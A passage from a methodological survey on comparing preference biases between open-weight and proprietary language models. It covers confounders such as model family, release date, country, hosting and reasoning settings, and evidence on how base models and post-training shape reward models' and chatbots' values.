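That calculation shows only whether these seven models differ on average from these four. A claim about open-weight models in general must also account for the choice of models. Treating each model's rate as one observation does this and gives an interval of about −10 to 18 points. More questions would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of its width comes from real differences between models. The intervals for the title swap also don't account for the choice of models, because Trabelsi and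 colleagues resampled the pairs of jobs but kept the same 11 models.

Even 11 models may overstate the evidence, because models from one family tend to resemble each other. Qwen3 and Qwen3.6 belong to different generations, but both recommended AI in 81% of lists, and their salary and degree results were nearly the same. If researchers test *k* models from each family, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then *n* models carry about as much information as

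*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. With four models from each of two families and a correlation of 0.8, eight models are worth about 8/3.4 ≈ 2.4. Adding another version of Llama therefore says less about open-weight models than adding the first model from a new developer.

The problem is most severe when one model represents a whole group. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of how groups of language models develop their own codes for communicating, used a regression to compare open-weight and proprietary learners and found that the open-weight learner benefited less from seeing more of the group's history (*p* = 0.042). The only open-weight learner was Llama 3.3 70B, while the proprietary ones were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the regression can't distinguish an effect of open weights from an effect specific to Llama 3.3.

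*To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) makes a similar comparison. Google's Gemma 3 agreed less with human groups about who should lead them than any of the proprietary models did, and it responded less to information about people's identity. Other open-weight models might behave differently.

Proprietary models also differ too much from one another to serve as a single reference point. In *OMIT the Action* (2026), which measures whether models prefer harmful inaction to action, GPT-4o mini favoured inaction about as often as small open-weight models. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured it least but had the strongest bias towards action. Averaging their results would wrongly suggest that both models have moderate biases.

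*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared how strongly three proprietary models lean towards individualist values. Claude's and GPT-5.4's biases were almost identical, differing by 0.017 standard deviations, while Gemini's was about a third of a standard deviation weaker. The paper suggests that Gemini's multilingual training and Claude's training on principles of autonomy contributed to the gap, but it did not test either explanation.

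### Allowing for age, capability and country

Researchers can try to separate openness from other differences with a regression in which each model is one observation:

*y*(m) = β₀ + β₁ open(m) + β₂ capability(m) + β₃ date(m) + β₄ country(m) + *u*(family of m) + *e*(m).

Here *y*(m) is the bias of model *m*, such as how often it picks the longer answer. open(m) is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a proprietary one, so β₁ is the expected difference in bias between an open-weight model and a proprietary one that match on capability, release date and country. The term *u* covers whatever the models in a family share, and *e* is the remaining error.

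The following invented example shows why release date can matter. The bias is the percentage of pairs in which a model picks the longer answer.

| Years after January 2024 | Open-weight models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 0.5 | 55% | None |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 70%, 70% |
| 2.5 | None | 75% |
| Average | 58.75% | 68.75% |

The proprietary models have an average bias 10 points higher than the open-weight models. But open-weight and proprietary models released at the same time have the same bias, and bias rises by 10 points a year in both groups. The proprietary models are a year newer on average, which accounts for the entire gap. A regression that included both variables would estimate β₁ = 0 for openness and β₃ = 10 points per year for release date.

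This works because some open-weight models have the same release date as some proprietary ones. If every open-weight model were older than every proprietary one, the estimate would depend on assuming that the bias rises in a straight line through the period between them. In the data from Trabelsi and colleagues, the identifiers of all four proprietary models date from April to July 2026, so those models vary little in age.

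Capability is harder to define. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists release dates for 47 models, 23 open-weight and 24 proprietary, and where possible their ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. A researcher could use these dates and ratings in a regression. However, if a developer released a model in several sizes, the list uses the highest rating, which would overstate the capability of a smaller version. Users' votes also reflect their preferences about length and style, so adjusting for the ratings could remove part of the bias the researcher wants to measure.

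Controlling for benchmark scores may not fully control for capability. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) found that proprietary models were more accurate than open-weight models that performed at the same level on established benchmarks. GPT-5.5 reached about 84% on its text problems, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached about 74%. One possible explanation is that some developers tune their models more closely to the established tests. If so, two models with equal benchmark scores may still differ in capability, and the regression would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to openness. The result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that a gap in preferences would also persist.

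Comparing open-weight and proprietary models that perform about equally well on the task itself avoids some of these problems, when such models exist. *ProfBench* (2025) tested judges on work that requires professional knowledge. The open-weight Kimi K2 scored 0.2 points below the best proprietary judge without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b scored 1.5 points below the best proprietary judge with reasoning. A study of judges' biases could compare pairs like these, because differences in judging ability would explain little of any gap in bias.

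A model's country of origin is often impossible to separate from its openness, since most widely tested Chinese models are open-weight. In the October version of the AI study, three of the seven open-weight models are Chinese, and none of the proprietary ones are. The Chinese models recommended AI in 77.7% of lists, almost exactly the proprietary average, while the other four open-weight models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite) did so in 70.8%. The small gap between open-weight and proprietary models therefore comes from those four, but they are too few, and their rates vary too widely (from 57% to 86%), to establish a pattern.

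Even Hung's original eight models, chosen to separate openness from region of origin, included no proprietary Chinese model. The effect of openness therefore had to be estimated from the five Western models. Two of those were open-weight, and both were built on Llama 3.1 70B, so the open-weight side of the comparison would rest on a single base model.

Llama models are all open-weight and GPT models are all proprietary, so if each family had its own coefficient, the effect of openness could not be separated from the family effects. Researchers can instead treat the family effects as random draws from one distribution, which lets them compare families while recognising that models within a family are related. But with 11 models, five coefficients and ten families, the estimates would be very imprecise.

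Whether to adjust the gap between open-weight and proprietary models for differences such as age depends on the question. Someone choosing between the models available today needs the unadjusted gap, because an older model's bias will affect their results even if age causes the gap. Deciding whether developers should publish weights requires the adjusted gap, because that decision depends on what would happen to an otherwise identical model.

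### Caution in cancer treatment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* that open-weight and proprietary models behaved differently. They tested four proprietary and five open-weight models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, 1,586 from US clinical guidelines and the rest from published cases of colorectal cancer. A model could recommend a next step, send the patient to another part of the guidelines, or ask for more information.

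GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much more decisive than the other seven models. They proceeded or redirected the patient in 27% and 33% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the others. They also made dangerous errors more often. On about 21% of the guideline questions, they acted when they should have stopped or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The other models did so on 4% to 8%.

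Zhang and colleagues found that all five open-weight models were cautious, but so were two of the four proprietary ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe the open-weight models as a cautious cluster and suggest that their developers share an approach to training. The other two models were decisive. If the reasons were unrelated to openness, the chance that both would be proprietary is (4/9) × (3/8) = 1/6, so the result is weak evidence for a difference between the groups.

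Gemini provides the clearest evidence against attributing differences between models to whether they are open-weight or proprietary. Between versions 2.5 and 3.1, the number of guideline questions on which it acted when it should have stopped rose from 56 to 158. Premature treatment choices rose from 48 to 173, and requests for further evidence fell from 155 to four. Both versions are proprietary and come from one developer, so something else must have changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to training for more independent action, which is plausible, although Google's training data are not public.

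Release date is less of a problem here than in many comparisons, because eight of the nine models came out within five months of each other. But country is completely confounded with model type, since all five open-weight models are Chinese and all four proprietary ones are American. Any difference between the groups could just as well reflect the developers' country.

The evidence that the open-weight models form a cluster is also limited. Zhang and colleagues checked how often two models received the same verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) and named three pairs that agreed on 78% to 80% of questions. Those pairs involve only three models, two of which are versions of GLM. Models with similar accuracy can also agree more often, and these three all answered between 31.8% and 32.5% of the guideline questions correctly. Claude answered 37.2% correctly and Gemini 3.1 answered 15.8%,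 so their verdicts must have differed on at least 21.4% of the questions, and they could have agreed on at most 78.6%.

It is also unclear how much caution the test should reward. Zhang and colleagues say that 84% of the guideline questions require a model to ask for more information. But that figure includes 920 questions about choosing between permitted treatments, and elsewhere they say these questions require the model to select one. Without them, the share is 26%. Caution also had a drawback, because on 3% to 9% of questions a model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not commit to it. Qwen, GLM-5 and MiniMax, all among the cautious models, did this most often. A study of preference bias would also need doctors' answers to the same questions, to show whether the cautious or the decisive models were closer to human practice.

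### Differences in how researchers run the models

Two models with the same preferences can appear different if researchers run them differently. Michaelov and colleagues therefore think comparisons involving a proprietary service could be reliable only if the provider guaranteed a fixed version and revealed or removed the components around the model. Chawla and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only open-weight models, so their study can't compare them with proprietary ones.

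System prompts can have very large effects on a model's preferences. GPT-4o, for example, preferred its own name on the public website but not through the API. A researcher who compared the website with an open-weight model running without a system prompt could mistake the effect of the prompt for a difference between proprietary and open-weight models. Some chat services also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so the same question can get different answers from two accounts. Researchers should use an API for both groups where possible and supply the same system prompt.

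Filters and refusals can create an apparent gap between open-weight and proprietary models by removing answers. Suppose both groups would choose option A on 60 of 100 questions and option B on 40. If a filter blocks 20 of the proprietary models' B answers, A's share of their remaining answers is 60/80, or 75%. The proprietary models then seem to choose A 15 percentage points more often than the open-weight ones. This problem did not arise in the AI study because every model gave a usable answer to every question.

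Reasoning settings also affect preferences. In *ProfBench*, more reasoning usually brought judges closer to human ratings but also increased their bias towards answers from particular models, especially OpenAI's o3. Comparing a proprietary model that reasons by default with an open-weight model that doesn't would mix the effect of reasoning with any difference between the groups. To avoid this, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) disabled reasoning in Qwen 3.6 and the three proprietary models it tested. It also left older Gemma and Llama models out of the main analysis and used them to compare generations separately. Trabelsi and colleagues disabled reasoning where they could, but ran Gemini 3.5 Flash at its minimal setting. Results without reasoning are easier to compare, but they may not describe the product people use.

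Results for an open-weight model can depend on who runs it. Many researchers reach these models through companies that host other developers' models, and those companies may use different software or compressed weights. Compression stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the token probabilities, so it can reverse a close choice. Zhang and colleagues accessed all nine models, open-weight and proprietary, through one gateway, OpenRouter, but the settings of the underlying hosts are uncertain. Trabelsi and colleagues ran the open-weight models themselves and used OpenRouter for the proprietary ones, so they knew the settings only for the open-weight models.

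Their own settings also varied across models. They used an eight-bit version of Qwen3 235B and stored some of DeepSeek's intermediate results in eight bits. DeepSeek was also the outlier on salaries. Its other two results were ordinary, so a technical fault is unlikely, but repeating the salary task at full precision would help rule one out.

Proprietary providers rarely disclose their hardware, software or level of compression. They can also update a model under the same product name, and this can change results substantially. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% in how well they recognised prime numbers, though this was a test of ability rather than preference bias.

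Researchers can estimate some of these effects by asking one open-weight model the same questions on their own hardware and through a hosted service. The weights are nominally the same, so any difference larger than the variation between repeated runs must come from the hosting. A gap between open-weight and proprietary models is worth interpreting only if it is larger than this hosting difference.

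### Comparing models from the same developer

A stronger design compares open-weight and proprietary models from one developer. Google offers Gemma alongside Gemini, OpenAI gpt-oss alongside GPT, and Meta Muse Glimmer alongside Muse Spark. The models in each pair also share a country of origin, and their developers probably use some of the same data and methods for both.

For each developer *d*, the researcher subtracts the proprietary model's bias from the open-weight model's bias and then averages the differences:

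difference = (1/*D*) Σ (*y*(open, *d*) − *y*(proprietary, *d*)),

where *D* is the number of developers. Anything that affects both of a developer's models equally cancels out.

Few, if any, published studies of preference bias use this as their main design, but some include a suitable pair by chance. The next table shows two pairs from Google.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
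|---|---|---|
| Sharing a resource with the person from the Global South | Gemma 3n E2B: 14.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 86.8% |
| AI in the top five recommendations | Gemma 4 31B: 86% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 82% |
| Extra overestimate of AI salaries | Gemma 4 31B: 5.8 points | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 4.6 points |
| Extra overestimate of AI degrees | Gemma 4 31B: 22% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 13% |

Gemma 3n E2B and Gemini 2.5 Pro have very different results, but this probably has more to do with size than openness. Gemma 3n E2B is a very small model designed for devices such as phones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model when it came out. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.5 Flash are a closer match, and their results hardly differ. Gemma 4 31B favoured AI slightly more on all three measures, but the two models' intervals overlap widely.

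Open-weight and proprietary models from the same developer can differ in more than whether their weights are public. A company may publish a smaller model than it sells, train it partly on the larger model's outputs, or add stronger safeguards because it can't withdraw the weights later. These differences are hard to check from outside. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight release since GPT-2, but that OpenAI has not published its training details. Researchers should therefore compare models with similar dates and capabilities, and describe the result as the effect of a developer's whole approach to its open-weight releases.

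The small number of developers also limits precision. If the differences for three developers were 2, −3 and 4 percentage points, the average would be 1 point, but the 95% interval would run from about −8 to 10. Adding pairs from earlier generations, such as Gemma 3 with a Gemini model of the same period, would improve the estimate for each developer but would be less useful for generalizing to other developers' models.

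Each difference also needs to be compared with the ordinary variation between a developer's releases. In the oncology study, the rate of dangerous errors rose by 14 percentage points from one proprietary Gemini model to the next. A 10-point gap between Gemma and Gemini on that measure would be smaller than the gap between those two proprietary models.

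## What a base model passes on to the models built from it

Openness can't itself cause a preference bias, so the differences between models must come from how developers make them. The base model is one possible source. Developers build chatbots, judges and reward models by further training a base model, or a version that has already had instruction training, on far less data than was used in pretraining. If the starting model already favours certain answers, the finished model may favour them too.

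Researchers can test whether a base model's preferences persist by giving different base models the same later training and checking whether the resulting models still differ. To see whether later training changes preferences, they can train copies of one base model in different ways and compare the results.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The contrast between "Love" in a Gemma-based reward model and "freedom" in a Llama-based one comes from a single question. To look for a broader difference, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two kinds of concern. **Agency** words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", are about achieving individual goals, while **communion** words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", are about relationships.

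They wrote 54 versions of the question, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst. A reward model needs a separate run for each answer it scores, so they scored 263 dictionary words instead of the whole vocabulary. They did this with ten reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, and compared the median ranks of the agency and communion words. Earlier scores for every token, available for only two questions, showed the same tendency.

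On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The reversal is important because if a model scored certain words highly whatever the question, perhaps because they are common in its training text, the difference would be the same on both sets of questions.

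The differences had Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The groups therefore overlap a great deal. If both groups' results were normally distributed with equal spread, a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 62% of the time. Both groups also had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

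A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The pattern for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so those differences may have little to do with what the models treat as good.

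In the group's 2025 study, the base model accounted for only 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked tokens. Part of that may be due to model size, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than eight billion.

### The difference before reward training

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the models they were built from. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, which are closer in size, on 82 nouns that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies. They ranked the nouns by the probability each model gave them as an answer.

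The pattern from the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions, appeared again in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. For this pair, at least, the difference existed before any instruction training or preference data.

A dictionary can only reveal differences that its compilers thought to include. To search the whole shared vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. The idea comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. A developer who trains a model π₁ with a reward *r* usually tries to raise the average reward while penalising any departure from π₁. For a prompt *x*, the best possible result is a model π₂ that gives each answer *y* the probability

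π₂(*y*|*x*) = π₁(*y*|*x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*,*y*)) / *Z*(*x*).

Here β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

*r*(*x*,*y*) = (1/β) · [ln(π₂(*y*|*x*) / π₁(*y*|*x*)) + ln *Z*(*x*)].

Since ln *Z*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the ranking of answers depends only on the log of the probability ratio, called the **implicit reward** between the two models. The formula works for any two models with a shared set of tokens, as long as π₁ gives some probability to everything π₂ might produce. For example, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, even though Llama wasn't made by training Gemma.

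The raw ratio has a practical flaw, because it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. With *p* for the probability under π₁ and *q* for the probability under π₂, the **mixture-weighted log-ratio** is

½(*p* + *q*) · (ln *q* − ln *p*).

| Token | *p* | *q* | Log-ratio | Average probability | Weighted score |
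|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| A junk token | One in a billion | One in a million | 6.91 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000035 |

On the raw ratio, the junk token scores five times as high as the plausible answer. After weighting, its score is almost zero.

To check the method, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten authority words, such as "duty" and "obedience", and then tried to recover those words by comparing the copy with the original. On questions not used in training, the weighted score ranked all ten words at the top, provided the prompt had the same format as in training. Three of the seven alternative scores also did this. The weighted score was one of the two that worked best with a different format. Swapping the copy and the original reverses its ranking.

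They then applied the score to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the question about the greatest thing ever. Of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above a formatting mark. They did not use a dictionary for this search, so the contrast between the two words is one of the largest differences between the models on that question.

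"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, which ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters. But the pairings reuse the same ten models and one question, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate tests.

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size, which could just mean that larger models answer more confidently. If Gemma gives "Love" 60% and "Freedom" 20%, and Llama does the opposite, the gap between the two weighted scores is 0.88. At 90% and 5%, the gap is 2.75, even though each model still has the same favourite.

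### Reward models trained from different starting points

The comparisons so far used models that developers had trained in different ways. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and used it to score every token in the vocabulary.

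Training on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection narrowed the gap in agency and communion between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models but did not close it. The gap was widest at the start, shrank over the first four saved copies, and then stayed about the same until training ended at around 9,600 steps. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors". The Llama-based model moved in the opposite direction, raising its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowering its score for "accuracy".

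Christian and colleagues repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection and found that the amount of data had more effect than its source. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma.

Two further results suggest that this figure isn't a general threshold:

- **Qwen:** A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the others didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after training on the largest set.
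- **Another training method:** Reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma. Their method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. These models therefore don't show that ordinary training on 630,000 pairs would fail.

Christian and colleagues tracked the gap on a single question. Each condition seems to have had only one training run, so some of the differences between conditions could be chance. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training every parameter might erase more of the starting model's influence.

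They didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, but the formula for π₂ shows that a chatbot could pick up a base model's leanings in two ways. The chatbot's own starting model supplies π₁, and the reward model's starting model influences *r*. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to answer "Love" or "Freedom", and the reward model scores "Freedom" one point higher. With β = 1, the odds after training are e to 1 in favour of "Freedom", or about 73%. If the chatbot had started with odds of e to 1 in favour of "Love", the two influences would cancel and it would end at 50%. The penalty for departing from π₁ therefore protects a chatbot from a biased reward model only by keeping it closer to any biases it already had.

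### Two base models crossed with two sets of instructions

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares how the base model and the instruction data influence a model's cognitive biases. These are systematic departures from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment when its description gives a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate.

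Each test compares a neutral question with a version containing something that should make no difference. In the anchoring test, for instance, the neutral version asks how much to allocate for some purpose, and the other version first asks whether the amount should be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the model's answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. It measures how far the model departs from a rational standard, so it doesn't show whether people would be more or less biased than the model.

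Itzhak and colleagues trained two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on two sets of instruction data. Tulu 2 consists of conversations, and Flan covers more than a thousand language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, changing the random seed (the number that determines the order of the data and other chance elements of training). They then tested each resulting model for 32 biases, so each model had 32 scores.

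If instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar lists. If the base model did, models with the same base should. To see which grouping fitted better, Itzhak and colleagues used the **silhouette score**. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the other models in its own group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette is

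*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score for the grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight groups that lie far apart. A score of 0 means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other one.

| How the models were grouped | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette, about 6,000 scenario scores |
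|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.066 |
| By an algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 | 0.052 |

Grouping the models by base model worked better than grouping them by instruction data, and with 32 scores it did as well as an algorithm that chose its own two groups. But its score of 0.104 is modest, as models were on average only 12% further from models with the other base than from models with the same base. The figure was 4% for instruction data and 1% for random groups.

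The low scores partly reflect noise. Some biases were strong with one seed and close to zero with another, and random variation across 32 scores makes every model look distant from every other. The scores also don't measure each factor's share of the cause, so 0.104 against 0.028 doesn't mean the base model matters almost four times as much. In the more detailed comparison, which scored individual scenarios, instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, and the base model's lead was smaller.

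The base models often passed on biases that were invisible in their own answers. The next table shows three of the biases before and after each developer's original instruction training. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, after training | T5, base | T5, after training |
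|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Neither base model showed much belief bias on valid arguments, yet training pushed the two in opposite directions. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base. They propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out. The base models may also have followed the questions too poorly to show any bias, since near-random answers give a score near zero.

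An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), had chat models choose between imaginary slot machines. The models tended to value a machine relative to the one they had seen beside it, as people do, even when this led to a worse choice later. The study also found preliminary evidence of these relative values in the last layer of a purely pretrained model. As with the probes trained on judges' activations, this doesn't establish that the pretrained model would have made the same mistakes.

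Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, but they checked their result on versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu 2 or shared chatbot conversations. These models also grouped by base model. In both comparisons, "base model" covers everything that differed before instruction training, including the architecture and pretraining text.

### Honesty and kindness during training

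The base model also had a lasting effect on how the models built from it balance honesty against politeness. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models situations such as a friend asking a speaker how their cake tasted. The speaker's true opinion ranged from one to five stars, and the model chose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing".

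To interpret the choices, Murthy and colleagues used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes that the probability of a remark *u* is proportional to e^(α*U*(*u*)), where

*U* = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × presentation.

Information is how well the remark lets the listener work out the true rating, and kindness is how good the remark would make the listener feel. Presentation is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. That balance is a separate quantity, φ, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The weights come from fitting the formula to the choices, and α sets how closely the choices follow *U*.

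Researchers trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of two feedback datasets with each of two methods, which gave eight combinations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains it using a reward model's scores.

The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The Qwen models kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on presentation than the Llama models, whichever dataset or method Murthy and colleagues used. The feedback data still shifted both Qwen and Llama. UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, while a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher weight on kindness.

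The projected balance was an exception. With DPO, φ came close to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama, but with PPO it ended near 0.7 for both models on both datasets. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may be why they ended near the same value. ArmoRM is one of the Llama-based models that Christian and colleagues tested, so some of Qwen's final balance may have come from a Llama model. Each training stage made only one pass through the data, and a longer run might have closed more of the gap.

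### Evidence that later training changes values

Two of the models in Hung's study, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes 3, have the same base weights and differ only in post-training. Their preferences across the study's 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, lower than expected if the base model determined them. Llama's preferences were much closer to those of unrelated models, with correlations of 0.60 with DeepSeek and 0.57 with GPT.

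The correlation of 0.05 between Hermes and Llama isn't strong evidence for post-training, as Hung accepts. Hermes gave few valid answers, often because it hit the length limit, and its profile didn't correlate above 0.26 with any other model's. Noise alone could cause such low correlations. If only 10% of the variation in Hermes's scores were real, compared with 80% for Llama, two identical underlying profiles would correlate at √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.28. With just 15 outcomes, the 95% interval around 0.05 also runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. The pair is a good test in principle, and a repeat with a higher length limit would be informative.

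*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that post-training changes values. The researchers started with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of three to eight billion parameters and measured their stances throughout training. The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

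Bhatia and colleagues first trained the models on either WildChat, an instruction dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, one of synthetic instructions and answers. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The models' answers moved toward the stance of the data. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that model's share of neutral answers by one point and its share of supportive answers by 15. The Qwen models shifted in broadly the same way.

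Further training on two popular preference datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although on climate change one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and another by 20. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style and took similar stances, so the data did little to push the models toward different ones.

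To test that explanation, they created 9,453 prompts with one supportive and one opposing answer each, and labelled one side as preferred. With this data, the training method made a large difference:

- **DPO** raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was the preferred one. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only part of the way.
- **SimPO**, a simpler variant that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, raised support by 15 points.
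- **PPO** changed it by two points or less in either direction, because the method penalises departures from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed more change.

A proprietary model provides similar evidence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a 2026 post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) together seemed to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, with later stages such as reinforcement learning contributing less. The team calls the post informal and doesn't extend the claim to other model families. The result also doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of supervised fine-tuning.

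### Where the findings conflict

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Christian et al., Murthy et al. and Bhatia et al. all found that ordinary preference data leaves much of the starting model unchanged. The studies conflict over instruction data. Itzhak et al. found that it had a weaker influence than the base model, while Bhatia et al. found that it determined the models' stances.

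The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. A model can copy a neutral or supportive tone directly from its training examples, whereas neither Tulu 2 nor Flan was designed to teach anchoring or belief bias. A move towards neutral answers may also mean that a model has become less likely to state a view, even though it would still choose the same side if it had to. The training method may also matter, since Bhatia and colleagues updated all the parameters and Itzhak and colleagues mainly used LoRA.

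Later training can also change a model a great deal without removing the influence of its base. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of supportive answers:

| | Before instruction training | After dataset A | After dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Base model 2 | 50% | 90% | 60% |

Changing the dataset shifts the result for a given base model by 30 points, and the base models differ by 20 points whichever dataset is used. These figures don't show which influence is larger in general. If the two datasets had been more alike, the base model would have appeared to matter more.

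Bhatia and colleagues followed the first approach. They studied only post-training and left separating its effects from those of pretraining to future work. To settle the question, a study should train each of several base models on each of several datasets that clearly differ in the values they express, and report both effects in the same units.

### How far the evidence extends

Apart from Google's post, all of this controlled evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can't obtain a proprietary base model and retrain it. Most of the models are also small. The retraining experiments by Christian, Itzhak, Murthy, Bhatia and their colleagues used base models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. The comparisons of token probabilities included models with up to 70 billion parameters but involved no retraining. Hung's pair of models is also that large, but one of them, Hermes, gave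 too few usable answers.

Developers of leading proprietary models probably use much more post-training than any of these experiments did, and they can choose examples to change a model's values. A base model's influence could be weaker in those models, or it could persist in areas that the examples don't cover.

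## Architecture, training text and other models' outputs as causes

The base model influences the biases of the models built from it. The OLMo and T5 models that Itzhak and colleagues compared differ in architecture (the design of the network), tokenizer, training text and training method, any of which could have caused the difference in their biases.

To separate architecture from training text, a researcher would train two architectures, A and B, on each of two bodies of text, 1 and 2, with the same tokenizer and settings. If *y*(A1) is the bias of architecture A after training on text 1, then

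- architecture effect = ½[(*y*(A1) − *y*(B1)) + (*y*(A2) − *y*(B2))];
- text effect = ½[(*y*(A1) − *y*(A2)) + (*y*(B1) − *y*(B2))].

Comparing two existing models gives only *y*(A1) − *y*(B2), which is the sum of the architecture and text effects. A gap of 10 points could come entirely from architecture, entirely from text, or from an architecture effect of 30 points and a text effect of −20. Each combination of architecture and text also needs several training runs, because the random starting weights can change the result.

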